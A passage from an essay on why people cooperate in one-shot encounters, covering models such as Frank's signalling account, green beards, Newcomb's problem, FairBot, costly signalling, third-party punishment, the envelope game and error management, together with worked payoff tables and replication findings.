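Frank, Gilovich and Regan paid their players $3, $2, $1 or nothing, which is Gauthier's game with every payoff tripled. His threshold can therefore be applied to their results without adjustment. The pooled odds ratio of 2.19 is not itself *m*/*x*, which compares chances instead of odds and is always smaller. How much smaller depends on how suspicious people are:

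| Defectors who pass as cooperators (*x*) | Cooperators who pass as cooperators (*m*) | *m*/*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 48% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.0 |

None of these exceeds the 2 that constrained maximisers need when almost everybody is one, let alone the 3 they need when they are half the population. Sparks and colleagues found that people expect too much cooperation, which puts real judges towards the top of the table. Even if the true odds ratio is 3.57, the top of the confidence interval, a judge could reach 3 only by being so suspicious that she recognised fewer than one cooperator in four. On this evidence, a constrained maximiser does worse than a straightforward one in Gauthier's game.

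The answer changes when help is worth more. For a cost *c* and benefit *b*, the same steps give a threshold ratio of (*b* + *c*)/(*b* − *c*) when half the population are constrained maximisers. A ratio of 1.4 is enough if the benefit is more than about six times the cost, as it is in much everyday help to strangers. For example, giving directions takes a minute and may save somebody an hour, so even a weak ability to read people could make being helpful worthwhile.

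A weakly accurate impression of someone can also add to what people know from other sources. In the previous section's hypothetical town, a favorable impression as accurate as those in these experiments would raise the chance that someone with a clean record is honest from 67% to about 73%.

The most direct test is to compare what cooperative and selfish players earn. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, accept that players who can make promises face to face predict each other better than chance. But selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, so evolution would favour the selfish. Frank's reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), allows theorists to suppose that people have tastes beyond self-interest only if those tastes plausibly do not hold them back in the competition for resources. By Frank's own standard, the finding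 about earnings is a relevant and serious objection.

### Copying the signs

The term "green beard" comes from a thought experiment by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. Such a gene could spread because its carriers help only each other. But if a mutation keeps the beard and removes the kindness, its carriers receive help without giving any, so they soon outnumber the true green beards and cooperation dies out.

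Frank's model has the same problem. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, explains that the model contains cooperators with one kind of sign and defectors with another, but no defectors with the cooperators' sign. If the model included them, they would take over. Frank's equilibrium therefore depends on assuming, without explanation, that defectors cannot look like cooperators.

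Koliofotis draws on Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* to explain why signs of cooperativeness could be reliable. If sympathy both makes people help and shows in their faces, a mutation that removed the sympathy would also remove the expression, so it could not produce people who look sympathetic but don't help. On this view, the expression is what biologists call an *index*, a sign that is reliable because an animal without the underlying quality cannot produce it. An animal can display an index without sacrificing anything, whereas some people make deliberate sacrifices to prove their good faith.

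One objection is that the brain may produce the feeling and the expression by separate mechanisms, so evolution could keep one and lose the other. Koliofotis replies that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the two probably share parts, and a change to one would affect the other. This makes a perfect copy harder to evolve, but a cheat only has to fool people who are right about 59% of the time. He can also learn to act sincere without any mutation.

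Manson and colleagues found a hint that some people are good at appearing cooperative. In one of their analyses, players expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation, although the pattern weakened when the analysis also included gestures. They also cite models that count against Frank's account. In these models, any mutation that lets defectors signal as easily as cooperators will spread, and guilt combined with some accuracy in reading people is not enough to keep out players who always defect.

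Another possibility is an arms race, in which cheats get better at deceiving and other people get better at detecting them. According to Manson and colleagues, this could lead to a mixture of frequent cooperation and rare exploitation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that neither side need win, but that one might gain an advantage. The payoffs seem to favour the cheats. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, a defector who fools a cooperator gains 4, by earning 6 instead of 2, while a cooperator who sees through a defector saves only 2. That would fit the weak accuracy in the experiments, but it would also fit if people's faces simply don't show much about what they will do when three dollars are at stake.

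### Being read and being alike

Two people can make the same choice because one has read the other's intentions, or because they are alike. If Ann and Cara reason in the same way, they may make the same choice even though neither has formed any opinion of the other. Whether this gives Ann a reason to cooperate is a version of an older puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, a person receives a closed box and may also take $1,000 from a transparent one. The closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the person to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. The person's choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking the thousand always leaves them $1,000 better off. Yet if the predictor is good, the people who get the million are mostly those who leave the thousand.

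In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) lets each prisoner take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves his $1,000. This is a donation game with a cost of $1,000 and a benefit of $1 million. Because the prisoners are similar people in the same position, each is a rough predictor of what the other will do.

The puzzle can arise even when the predictor is poor. Let *r* be the cost divided by the benefit. A player who treats their own choice as evidence about their partner's should cooperate if the two choices match with an average reliability above (1 + *r*)/2. With Lewis's payoffs, this threshold is 50.05%. In Gauthier's and Frank's games, the cost is half the benefit, so the threshold is 75%. The students in Manson and colleagues' experiment fell far short of this. They nearly always expected partners to do what they had done themselves,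 but they were right no more often than chance, so their own choices must have been very weak evidence about their partners.

Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that his partner would make the same choice, because whether he gets the million does not depend on what he does. This follows from *causal decision theory*, in which only the effects of a choice matter. In *evidential decision theory*, what a choice is evidence of also matters, so he should leave the thousand.

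In a one-shot donation game, where a player can pay a cost *c* to give their partner a benefit *b*, the player may have reason to cooperate because they care about the partner, because they resemble the partner, or because the partner predicts their choice and responds to it. If the player values a gain to the partner at a fraction *K* of a gain of their own, cooperating is worthwhile when *K* > *c*/*b*. If resemblance makes the partner more likely to cooperate by *C* when the player does, an evidential decision theorist cooperates when *C* > *c*/*b*. The same threshold applies to a difference of *R* that comes through the partner's prediction. Small amounts of each roughly add up. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the total must exceed one third, which a player could reach with a little concern for the partner, a little resemblance and a partner who predicts fairly well.

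A causal decision theorist accepts kindness as a reason to cooperate, since it is only a preference about what happens to somebody else. She does not accept resemblance as a reason, because Ann's choice does not change Cara's, however alike they are.

Prediction is harder for a causal theorist to deal with. Suppose a man asks a landlady for a room without paying a deposit, in a town he will never visit again. If he plans to leave without paying and it shows in his face, she will turn him away. The causal theorist agrees that he should become someone who pays his bills before he asks, because his state of mind affects what the landlady sees. But by the last morning she has already let him the room, and the same theory tells him to slip out. If he can foresee this when he asks for the room, the landlady may be able to see it too. Gauthier concluded that if a disposition is worth having, it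 is also rational to act on. The causal theorist accepts that the disposition is worth having, but still thinks that paying the bill is a mistake. Likewise, a causal theorist can accept the benefits of Christiano's integrity rule and still think that a particular act of following it is a mistake.

The man's face may also have little to do with what he does later. He might mean to pay when he arrives and think of a reason not to on the last night, which the landlady could not have seen in his face beforehand. Some signs also stay the same whatever he decides. Manson and colleagues cite research in which men with more masculine faces cooperated less, but a man cannot change such a face by resolving to be honest. Other people's ability to read him gives him a reason to be trustworthy only if what they see depends on what he is disposed to do.

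Someone who finds a lost wallet has even less to gain from others being able to judge their character, because the owner was gone before the finder picked up the wallet and so could not respond to the finder's character.

Even constrained maximisers who could read each other perfectly might not cooperate. Each cooperates if she expects the other to, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their dispositions. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this problem in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, using computer programs that can read each other's code before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Earlier theorists had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which is safe but defects against every other cooperator. The new program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with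 it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a theorem in logic by Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. Each FairBot's code guarantees that it cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so the theorem implies that both cooperate. If the logic it uses is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A causal decision theorist could choose to enter FairBot in such a contest, because the code she submits affects what her opponent's program does.

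## When cooperation is a credible signal of trustworthiness

People learn only a little about a stranger's honesty from a face or a short conversation, partly because a cheat can easily imitate a friendly manner. An act that a cheat would lose too much by imitating is better evidence. Such an act is a *costly signal*, meaning that it conveys a hidden quality because those who have the quality lose less or gain more by it than others would. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that some animals' ornaments work this way. A peacock's tail is a burden, so only a healthy male can bear a large one. If helping strangers is also a costly signal, people may gain by it even when the stranger never returns the help, because others who see it will want them as partners.

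### Who can afford the signal

Suppose Cara wants to swap evenings of babysitting with another parent. An evening costs the sitter 1 and is worth 3 to the parent who goes out, so each swap leaves both parents 2 better off. Ann has settled in the neighbourhood, and after each swap there is an 80% chance that she will want another. Honest swapping would last five swaps on average and be worth 10 to her, more than the 3 she would gain by letting Cara babysit once and never returning the favour. Ben is about to move away, and for him the chance is only 20%. Honest swapping would be worth 2.5 to him on average, so he does better to cheat. A parent is trustworthy here if the chance of another swap exceeds *c*/*b*, which is one third, so Ann is trustworthy and Ben is not.

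Cara cannot tell who is moving away, but she can see who helped at the school fair. Suppose she swaps only with parents who did:

| What helping at the fair costs | Ann, who gains 10 if Cara picks her | Ben, who gains 3 if Cara picks him | What Cara learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Helps and ends up with 8 | Helps and ends up with 1 | Nothing, since both helped |
| 5 | Helps and ends up with 5 | Stays at home | Which parent to trust |
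| 12 | Stays at home | Stays at home | Nothing, since neither helped |

Helping distinguishes Ann from Ben only if it costs between 3 and 10. Economists call this outcome, where the two types act differently, a *separating equilibrium*. In a *pooling equilibrium*, both types do the same thing, so an observer learns nothing from what people do. Minor politeness belongs in the top row of the table. Nearly everyone can manage it, so it is poor evidence of honesty, although rudeness may still count against a person.

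Helping at the fair is as hard for Ann as for Ben, and the signal works because Ann has more to gain. It would also work if Ann gained no more than Ben but found helping easier. *Cooperating to show that you care* gives an animal example of each kind. A hungry chick benefits more from food than a full one, so begging can be worthwhile only for the hungry chick. A good fighter can pick fights with less risk of injury than a poor one.

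The same article distinguishes signals of ability from signals of intent, and notes that most models are about ability. The difference matters for trust because a man who gives his town a library has shown that he is rich, but he may still cheat his business partners.

Herbert Gintis, Eric Alden Smith and Samuel Bowles applied costly signalling to cooperation in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (2001). In their model, a member of a group can provide something that benefits everybody, such as a feast or defence against enemies. Members do not interact repeatedly, so without the signal nobody would gain by providing it. But members differ in their quality as mates, allies or rivals, and those who provide for the group reveal their quality and attract better alliances. Under certain conditions this behaviour is stable, and it can also spread when rare, unlike tit-for-tat in a population of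 defectors.

Their model is mostly about ability, whereas the signallers in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* resemble Ann and Ben. Patient people are more likely to contribute to a joint project and more likely to repay trust later, so observers can infer trustworthiness from contributions. None of the model's conditions depend on how much benefit a contribution creates, so people could signal equally well by contributing to something useless, as with some displays of loyalty.

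The signalling explanation of cooperation doesn't show why the signal should be helpful, because Cara could just as well ask parents to burn some money. One possible answer is that groups do better when their members signal by helping each other than when they signal by wasting things. Another is that helping is more relevant to what a partner wants to know. For example, Ann's willingness to give up an evening for the school is more relevant to babysitting than her willingness to burn a banknote.

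### Choosing partners

A signal like Ann's benefits her only if other people use it to choose partners. If the school assigned babysitting partners by lot, Ann would gain nothing by helping at the fair. In the basic models of direct reciprocity, two players cannot change partners, and the only way to respond to a cheat is to stop helping. Theories of *partner choice* allow people to turn a candidate down or leave for someone better. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that the human sense of fairness evolved because people could choose their partners. A person who takes too large a share of a joint project loses partners to people who take less, and a person who accepts too small a share could do better elsewhere.

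Whether Cara needs a signal depends on how much she would lose by choosing badly. She loses 1 if she babysits once for someone who never returns the favour, and gains 10 from a partner like Ann. If she could try out every parent in turn, she would gain by trusting them all as long as more than one in eleven was like Ann. Signals become valuable when she has room for only one partner, or when a cheat could do her serious harm, as a dishonest lodger or business partner could.

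Competition changes how much a signal must cost to distinguish the people who might send it. Suppose Cara has only one place to offer, and a parent who helps at the fair has an even chance of getting it. Helping is then worth 5 to Ann on average and 1.5 to Ben. If helping costs 2, Ann helps and Ben stays at home, whereas the same cost was too low to distinguish them when Cara accepted every helper. If the chance drops to one in ten, helping is worth only 1 to Ann on average, so she stays at home too.

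People competing to be chosen as partners may also try to outdo each other in generosity, which the biologist Gilbert Roberts called *competitive altruism* in 1998. This fits the experiment in which players cooperated more once their ratings decided who got chosen. In these theories, people have a reason to help a stranger they will never see again, as long as someone who might later choose them as a partner finds out.

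### Punishing on someone else's behalf

People sometimes pay to punish someone who has mistreated another person. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models this punishment as a signal. An observer who sees someone punish a selfish act may infer that the punisher will not be selfish towards the observer.

The model has two roles, Signaller and Chooser. A Signaller is either trustworthy or exploitative, and a trustworthy one does best by cooperating when somebody trusts her. A Chooser decides whether to accept the Signaller as a partner without knowing her type. Punishing sometimes lowers the Signaller's payoff by less than being accepted raises it, and sometimes by more. She punishes only when it lowers her payoff by less.

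The signal works because trustworthy Signallers face the small cost more often. Jordan and colleagues offer two reasons. Punishment deters future harm, so victims or leaders may reward the punisher, and these rewards are worth more to people who already benefit from behaving well. Trustworthy people also tend to have more partners, who can protect them from retaliation and help them punish.

Suppose half of all Signallers are trustworthy, and that a Chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 from an exploitative one. The Chooser would lose 0.5 on average by accepting a random stranger. Suppose also that 40% of trustworthy Signallers and 10% of exploitative ones lose little by punishing, and that only they punish. Out of 100 Signallers, 20 trustworthy and 5 exploitative ones then punish. A Chooser who accepts only punishers gains 0.4 on average from each one.

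Let *G* be the share of trustworthy Signallers times the Chooser's gain from one, and *L* the share of exploitative Signallers times the Chooser's loss from one. In this example, *G* is 0.5 and *L* is 1. The Chooser gains by accepting punishers if trustworthy people are more than *L*/*G* times as likely as exploitative people to face the small cost. They are 4 times as likely, which is above the threshold of 2. The Chooser must also do better by rejecting people who do not punish, which requires exploitative people to be more than *G*/*L* times as likely as trustworthy people to face the large cost. They are 1.5 times as likely, which is above the threshold of 0.5. If *L* were smaller than *G*, there could also be a stable outcome in which Choosers accept everybody and nobody punishes.

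Now let the Signallers help people directly as well, and suppose that helping is cheap for 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones, whatever punishing costs them. The Chooser then sees the following among 100 Signallers:

| What the Chooser sees | Trustworthy | Exploitative | Average result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished, with no chance to help | 20 | 5 | +0.4 |
| Punished, but did not help when they could | 4 | 4.5 | −0.6 |
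| Helped, but did not punish | 24 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

Someone who punishes a selfish act but passes up a chance to help is now slightly more likely to be exploitative than trustworthy. Choosers therefore look only at helping, and Signallers stop punishing. If helping and punishing were about equally informative, Choosers would accept either act or demand both.

Jordan and colleagues tested this with online workers. In the first stage, a Helper decided whether to share money with a Recipient, and a Punisher could pay to punish a Helper who refused. The Signaller played as the Punisher, as the Helper, or played each role once, with different people. Signallers knew from the start that a Chooser would see their decisions before the second stage, when the Chooser could send the Signaller money. The researchers tripled this money, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

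| | Signaller could only punish (397 pairs) | Signaller could punish and help (393 pairs) | Signaller could only help (409 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra share sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points | – |
| Extra share returned by punishers | 8 points | none | – |
| Signallers who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra share sent to helpers | – | 37 points | 39 points |
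| Extra share returned by helpers | – | 22 points | 25 points |

Punishers were more trustworthy than people who declined to punish, and Choosers trusted them more, but both differences almost vanished when Signallers could also help. Helping was the better evidence of trustworthiness in every comparison. A further experiment suggests that Choosers did not trust punishers more simply out of fear. When the second stage was an ultimatum game, where Choosers would benefit from being generous to someone who might retaliate, they offered punishers only 3 points more than others, compared with 16 points more in the trust game.

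The experiments support the claim that people treat punishment as evidence of character better than they support the explanation for why it is evidence. The researchers did not vary what punishing or helping cost different people. They relied on the inclinations their subjects already had, which they think reflect the incentives of daily life. Punishment could also have fallen from 41% to 30% because people who had already given money away as Helpers felt they had done enough.

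Jordan and colleagues do not claim that punishers think about their reputation. They may punish out of outrage, and if so, they may also punish in anonymous games, where no one can learn anything about them from it.

### Cooperating without looking

People sometimes distrust a person who does the right thing after careful thought. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this in *Cooperate without looking* with a model they call the envelope game.

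Suppose Ann and Ben run a business together. Each week that Ann is loyal, both of them earn 1. Each week a rival firm also sends Ann a sealed envelope with an offer to betray Ben. Nine times out of ten the offer is worth 2 to her, and one time in ten it is worth 50. If she accepts, Ben loses 20. The game goes through the same steps every week:

1. The envelope arrives, and Ann decides whether to open it.
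2. She stays loyal or accepts the offer, which she can do without knowing what it is worth.
3. Ben sees whether she opened the envelope and whether she was loyal, and he decides whether to end the partnership.
4. If he continues, there is a 90% chance of another week.

Loyalty earns Ann 1 a week for ten weeks on average, so the partnership is worth 10 to her. The average offer is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. The partnership is therefore worth more than the average temptation but much less than the largest one. Ann's total earnings depend on what makes Ben leave:

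| What Ann does | Ben leaves if she opens an envelope | Ben leaves only if she betrays him |
|---|---|---|
| Stays loyal and never opens an envelope | 10 | 10 |
| Opens every envelope and stays loyal anyway | 1 | 10 |
| Opens every envelope and accepts only the large offer | 5.9 | 31.1 |
| Accepts the first offer, whatever it is | 6.8 | 6.8 |

If Ben leaves only when Ann betrays him, she does best to open every envelope and wait for the large offer. He gains 1 in nine weeks out of ten and loses 20 in the tenth, so he loses an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 a week for as long as he stays. If he leaves as soon as she opens an envelope, she does best to keep them all sealed. She then can't tell which week has the large offer, and the partnership is worth more to her than the average temptation.

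Let *a* be what Ann earns from a week of loyalty, *w* the chance of another week, *p* the chance of a small offer, and *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ what the small and large offers are worth. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

Cooperating while looking is an equilibrium only if *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ. In the example, *a*/(1 − *w*) is 10, which is more than 6.8 but less than 50, so only the first condition holds.

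Ben has no reason to care whether Ann looks if the partnership is worth more to her than the largest offer, since she will be loyal whatever she reads. The same is true if betrayal does him little harm. If he lost 5 instead of 20, he would gain 0.4 a week even if Ann took every large offer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that looking should bother people only when large temptations are rare and giving in to them does serious damage.

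Ben ends a profitable partnership if Ann opens the envelope, even if she then stays loyal, because a partner who looks will betray him when the offer is large enough. If there is even a small chance that Ann looks, he does better to pay attention to whether she does. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, cooperation without looking emerged under the same condition. Some populations instead reached another outcome, which is always stable, in which everybody in Ann's role betrayed their partner at the first chance and most people in Ben's role ended the partnership whatever Ann did.

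The argument depends on Ben being able to tell whether Ann has looked. If she steams envelopes open, then with the numbers above, looking earns her more than 10 unless he notices at least about half the time. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people often reveal that they have looked by asking questions, taking longer to answer, or sometimes blushing and stammering. They think the assumption that looking can be detected is more realistic than Frank's, since a person who is in love today might still be unfaithful tomorrow. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that people can't display love while checking their other options.

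### Not checking who is watching

Hoffman and colleagues extend the game to one-shot encounters by letting Ann learn, when she looks, how likely she is to meet her partner again. A person whom others trust because she never checks will also cooperate when nobody could repay or punish her. This would explain some unobserved cooperation, since people who don't check whether anyone is watching can't behave differently when nobody is.

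Suppose helping someone leaves Ann worse off by 1 unit and one encounter in ten is unobserved. If she checked every time and helped only when someone was watching, she would save an average of 0.1 units per encounter. If being caught checking lost her trust worth 10 units, checking would benefit her only if people noticed it less than one time in a hundred. She therefore has a strong reason not to glance around before helping when other people are present. The reason is weaker when she is plainly alone, as she is when she counts the takings at the tennis club, because she already knows that nobody is watching and nobody can see that she has thought about it.

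The model predicts that people will trust those who cooperate without calculating, and Hoffman and colleagues cite two experiments in its favour. In one, people read about someone returning a lost wallet and judged the finder more favourably if he did not hesitate. In the other, players cooperated more with people who had cooperated believing that nobody could repay them. People also see a friendship as less close if the friends repay favours immediately, which fits the idea that friends should not keep count. But a model built to explain familiar habits will fit many of them, so predictions about new situations are a better test.

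Hoffman and colleagues argue that people want others to ignore only their own costs and benefits when deciding whether to cooperate. A politician, for example, should consider casualties before starting a war, but not re-election. The wallet experiment can therefore be consistent with the model, even though employees could see how much money was inside and returned fuller wallets more often. A receptionist can consider what the owner stands to lose without considering what she could gain by keeping the wallet.

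### Tests of uncalculating cooperation

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested in two experiments whether people avoid calculating in order to look trustworthy. In the first, subjects chose whether to learn the exact cost of cooperating before deciding whether to cooperate. In the second, the researchers measured how long subjects spent considering the cost. In both, subjects were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they reached their decision. People who did so were also more trustworthy than people who cooperated after calculating, and observers trusted them more.

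The most important finding was that people calculated less when someone could see them doing it. A simpler explanation for uncalculating cooperation, that it saves effort, does not explain this effect.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the two experiments, which they picked at random. Their project tested one main result from each of 26 papers published in the same journal between 2015 and 2018. The replication had a sample of 1,826, compared with 735 in the original. The researchers chose sample sizes to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original, but they found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. The study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*,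 lists this as the only attempt to repeat it.

Twelve of the 26 results failed to replicate, and the effects in those twelve averaged about 3% of the original size. The effect on uncalculating cooperation was therefore probably also much smaller than it first seemed, or absent. Changes in online workers between the two studies may explain the failure, but 14 other results from the same period did replicate. The other experiment and the results that Holzmeister and colleagues did not test may still hold, though they now have less support than the original paper suggested.

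A related study casts doubt on how widely the idea applies. Hoffman and colleagues had suggested that anger is a way of punishing without looking, because an angry person ignores what they will lose by punishing. In *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) asked Americans whether they would sign petitions to punish someone over a politically divisive issue. Subjects could first read articles that opposed the petition. Evaluators from the same political side then rated the subjects and could reward them with money. Depending on the condition, the evaluators knew nothing about the subjects' choices, only whether they had signed, or both whether they had signed and whether they had read the articles.

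Across four studies with 10,343 participants, evaluators preferred people who signed, and liked signers better if they had read the articles. People signed more often when evaluators would know about it, and some signed without reading. When subjects knew that evaluators would see whether they had read the articles, more of them read the articles, and the number who signed without reading stayed the same or fell.

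The results do not directly contradict the envelope game. Ann learns from the envelope only what she would gain by betraying Ben, whereas someone who reads an opposing article may learn that the punishment is unjust. People may well admire someone who ignores her own interests and still expect her to find out whether the accused deserves to suffer. But the study shows that haste is not generally a good way to win trust, even among political allies. Outside a laboratory, it is often unclear why someone hesitates. A woman who pauses before returning a wallet may be tempted by the money, or she may be wondering how to find the owner.

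### Which acts of help can serve as signals

Signalling can sustain cooperation only if possible partners learn of the cooperative act and can choose whom to deal with, and if trustworthy people are more likely than cheats to perform it. Cheats must also lose more by performing the act than they would gain by winning those partners' trust.

Everyday help to strangers is often too easy to be a credible signal of trustworthiness. A man might give up his bus seat in front of a new colleague who may later choose whom to work with. But a cheat would also be willing to stand for ten minutes, so the colleague learns little about the man, except perhaps that he isn't rude.

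Returning a wallet with $94 in it is better evidence of trustworthiness than returning one with less, because a cheat would give up that much money only if being trusted were worth more to them. If employees in the wallet experiment expected their colleagues to find out, this could help explain why they returned fuller wallets more often. It is harder to explain why they also returned wallets more often when there was a key inside, since a finder gives up nothing more by returning the key. For reputation to explain this, the employees must have expected their colleagues to think worse of someone who kept a key.

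A receptionist who finds a wallet while working alone at night has no audience. She can tell her colleagues the next morning that she returned it, but a cheat who kept the last wallet he found could tell them the same story.

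## Treating a single encounter as the start of a longer one

People can rarely be certain that they will never meet a stranger again, or that nobody will learn what they did. This uncertainty could explain a good deal of one-shot cooperation, because a person usually loses more by cheating someone they meet again than by being kind to someone they don't.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains …*, imagine a tired traveller at an airport who declines to share a taxi with a stranger. The next day, the traveller finds at a job interview that the stranger heads the department. By avoiding a small inconvenience, the traveller has ruined their chances of getting the job.

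Biologists call the general principle *error management*. If an animal cannot avoid all mistakes, it does best to make more of the less serious kind. Raihani and Bshary give the example of a meerkat that hears an alarm call. Running from a false alarm wastes some time and energy, but ignoring a true one can be fatal, so a meerkat may do best to run whenever it hears a call.

### Strangers in the human past

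The argument refines the *mismatch account*, the view that people cooperate in one-shot encounters because their psychology developed in conditions where encounters were usually repeated and observed. In the simplest version, our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and lifelong acquaintances, where it helped to treat everyone as a future partner, and people still have that tendency in cities and laboratories. Supporters compare this to phobias, since people tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars and guns.

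Critics reply that hunter-gatherers also met strangers, for example when they traded or feuded with other groups. Raihani and Bshary point out that modern people favour their relatives, give more in public and cooperate less when a game is about to end. It is hard to see how they could do this if their minds treated every encounter as part of a lasting relationship.

The error-cost argument avoids this objection because it assumes only that our ancestors sometimes misjudged whether an encounter was one-shot. It is compatible with their having met strangers and usually judged correctly.

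### Simulating the two errors

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested the argument with computer simulations. Each generation had 500 agents, paired at random. Some pairs played a single round of the donation game, and others played repeated rounds with no fixed end. Agents that cooperated played tit-for-tat, and agents that defected did so in every round.

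Before choosing, each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher in lasting relationships. The cues for lasting relationships and one-shot encounters overlapped, so some lasting relationships looked like one-shot encounters. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring sometimes differed slightly from them. The simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

In one set of simulations, agents judged whether an encounter was one-shot as accurately as their cue allowed, and only their response to that judgment could evolve. The agents began by almost never cooperating when they believed an encounter was one-shot. If this had been the best policy, they would have kept to it.

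The table gives three results for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, with half of all pairs meeting only once. The payoff columns are a check by hand, for an agent who believes that the encounter is one-shot and meets a tit-for-tat partner:

| Chance that the agent is wrong | Average length of a lasting relationship | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | How often agents evolved to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
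| 16% | 5 rounds | 3.28 | 3 | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 4.88 | 3 | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 3.26 | 3 | 47% |

If the encounter is one-shot, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. If it turns into ten rounds, cooperating earns 20, while defecting still earns 3 because a tit-for-tat partner stops giving after the first round. With a 16% chance of a lasting relationship, cooperating earns 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 20 = 4.88 on average, compared with 3 for defecting.

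More generally, a cooperator gives up *c* in the first round and gains *b* − *c* in each later round, if there are any. Let *q* be the chance that the relationship lasts and *n* its average length in rounds if it does. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating is better when

*q*(*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c*.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperating is the better choice if *q*, the probability that an encounter starts a lasting relationship, exceeds 12.5% when such relationships average 5 rounds, 5.6% when they average 10, and 0.5% when they average 100. A person who expects lasting relationships to be long should therefore cooperate even when almost sure that an encounter is one-shot.

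The hand calculation shows the direction of selection but not how common cooperation becomes. Cooperating has almost the same advantage in the first and last rows of the table, yet cooperation evolved to 87% in one case and 47% in the other. Chance is a likely reason. When agents were wrong 7% of the time, only about 17 of the 500 in each generation mistook a lasting relationship for a one-shot encounter, compared with about 40 when they were wrong 16% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. Against a partner who always defects, a cooperator loses 1.

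In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed before believing that an encounter was one-shot. They evolved to need a lot of evidence. With a benefit of 3, they cooperated in about 60% of encounters that really were one-shot and defected in only 1% of lasting relationships. If they had made both errors equally often, the rate of each would have been about 16%.

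Delton and colleagues varied the benefit of help from 1.5 to 10, the average length of lasting relationships from 2 rounds to 100, and the share of one-shot encounters from 10% to 90%. Cooperation in apparent one-shot encounters failed to evolve mainly where relationships were so short, or help worth so little, that reciprocity could not evolve either. When agents defected by accident one time in twenty and their partners never forgave them, cooperation fell substantially only if 90% of encounters were one-shot.

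### Partners who forgive

In these simulations, an agent that defected in the first round could never make amends. McNally and Tanner objected in a letter to the journal that real people can start cautiously and cooperate later, and can forgive a partner who does so. If people do this, defecting in the first round of a lasting relationship is a much smaller mistake.

If an agent defects in the first round and cooperates from then on, tit-for-tat retaliates once and then goes back to cooperating. Over ten rounds the agent earns 3, then −1, then 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 18, while an agent who cooperates from the start earns 20. Mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-shot encounter now loses the agent 2 instead of 17.

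The option of making amends after defecting can reverse the result. With a 16% chance of a ten-round relationship, defecting first and then making amends earns 0.84 × 3 + 0.16 × 18 = 5.40, compared with 4.88 from cooperating. Cooperating at the start is better only if the chance of a lasting relationship is above one third, which is again *c*/*b*.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, accepted that forgiveness would reduce the advantage of cooperating, but argued that selection would still favour cooperating. The calculation shows that this is not always true. They also argued that hesitant strategies are a poor model of people, who often cooperate on the first move. That is correct, but the model is supposed to explain why people do so.

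In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013, a preprint of a study published in 2014) tested the objection by rerunning Delton and colleagues' model with other strategies. He kept all 750 combinations of payoffs, relationship lengths and cues. With the original strategies, cooperation evolved as before. Replacing permanent defection with DIMAS, a strategy that defects once and repents, reduced one-shot cooperation but did not eliminate it. DIMAS is named after the penitent thief in the Bible.

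The most damaging mixture contained two new strategies. *Tit-for-two-tats* is like tit-for-tat but retaliates only after two defections in a row. *Hesitant Grim* defects in the first round, cooperates in the second and continues to cooperate until its partner defects, after which it defects for good. Over ten rounds, the strategy in each row earns:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against tit-for-two-tats | Against Hesitant Grim |
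|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| **Hesitant Grim** | 5 | 21 | 18 |

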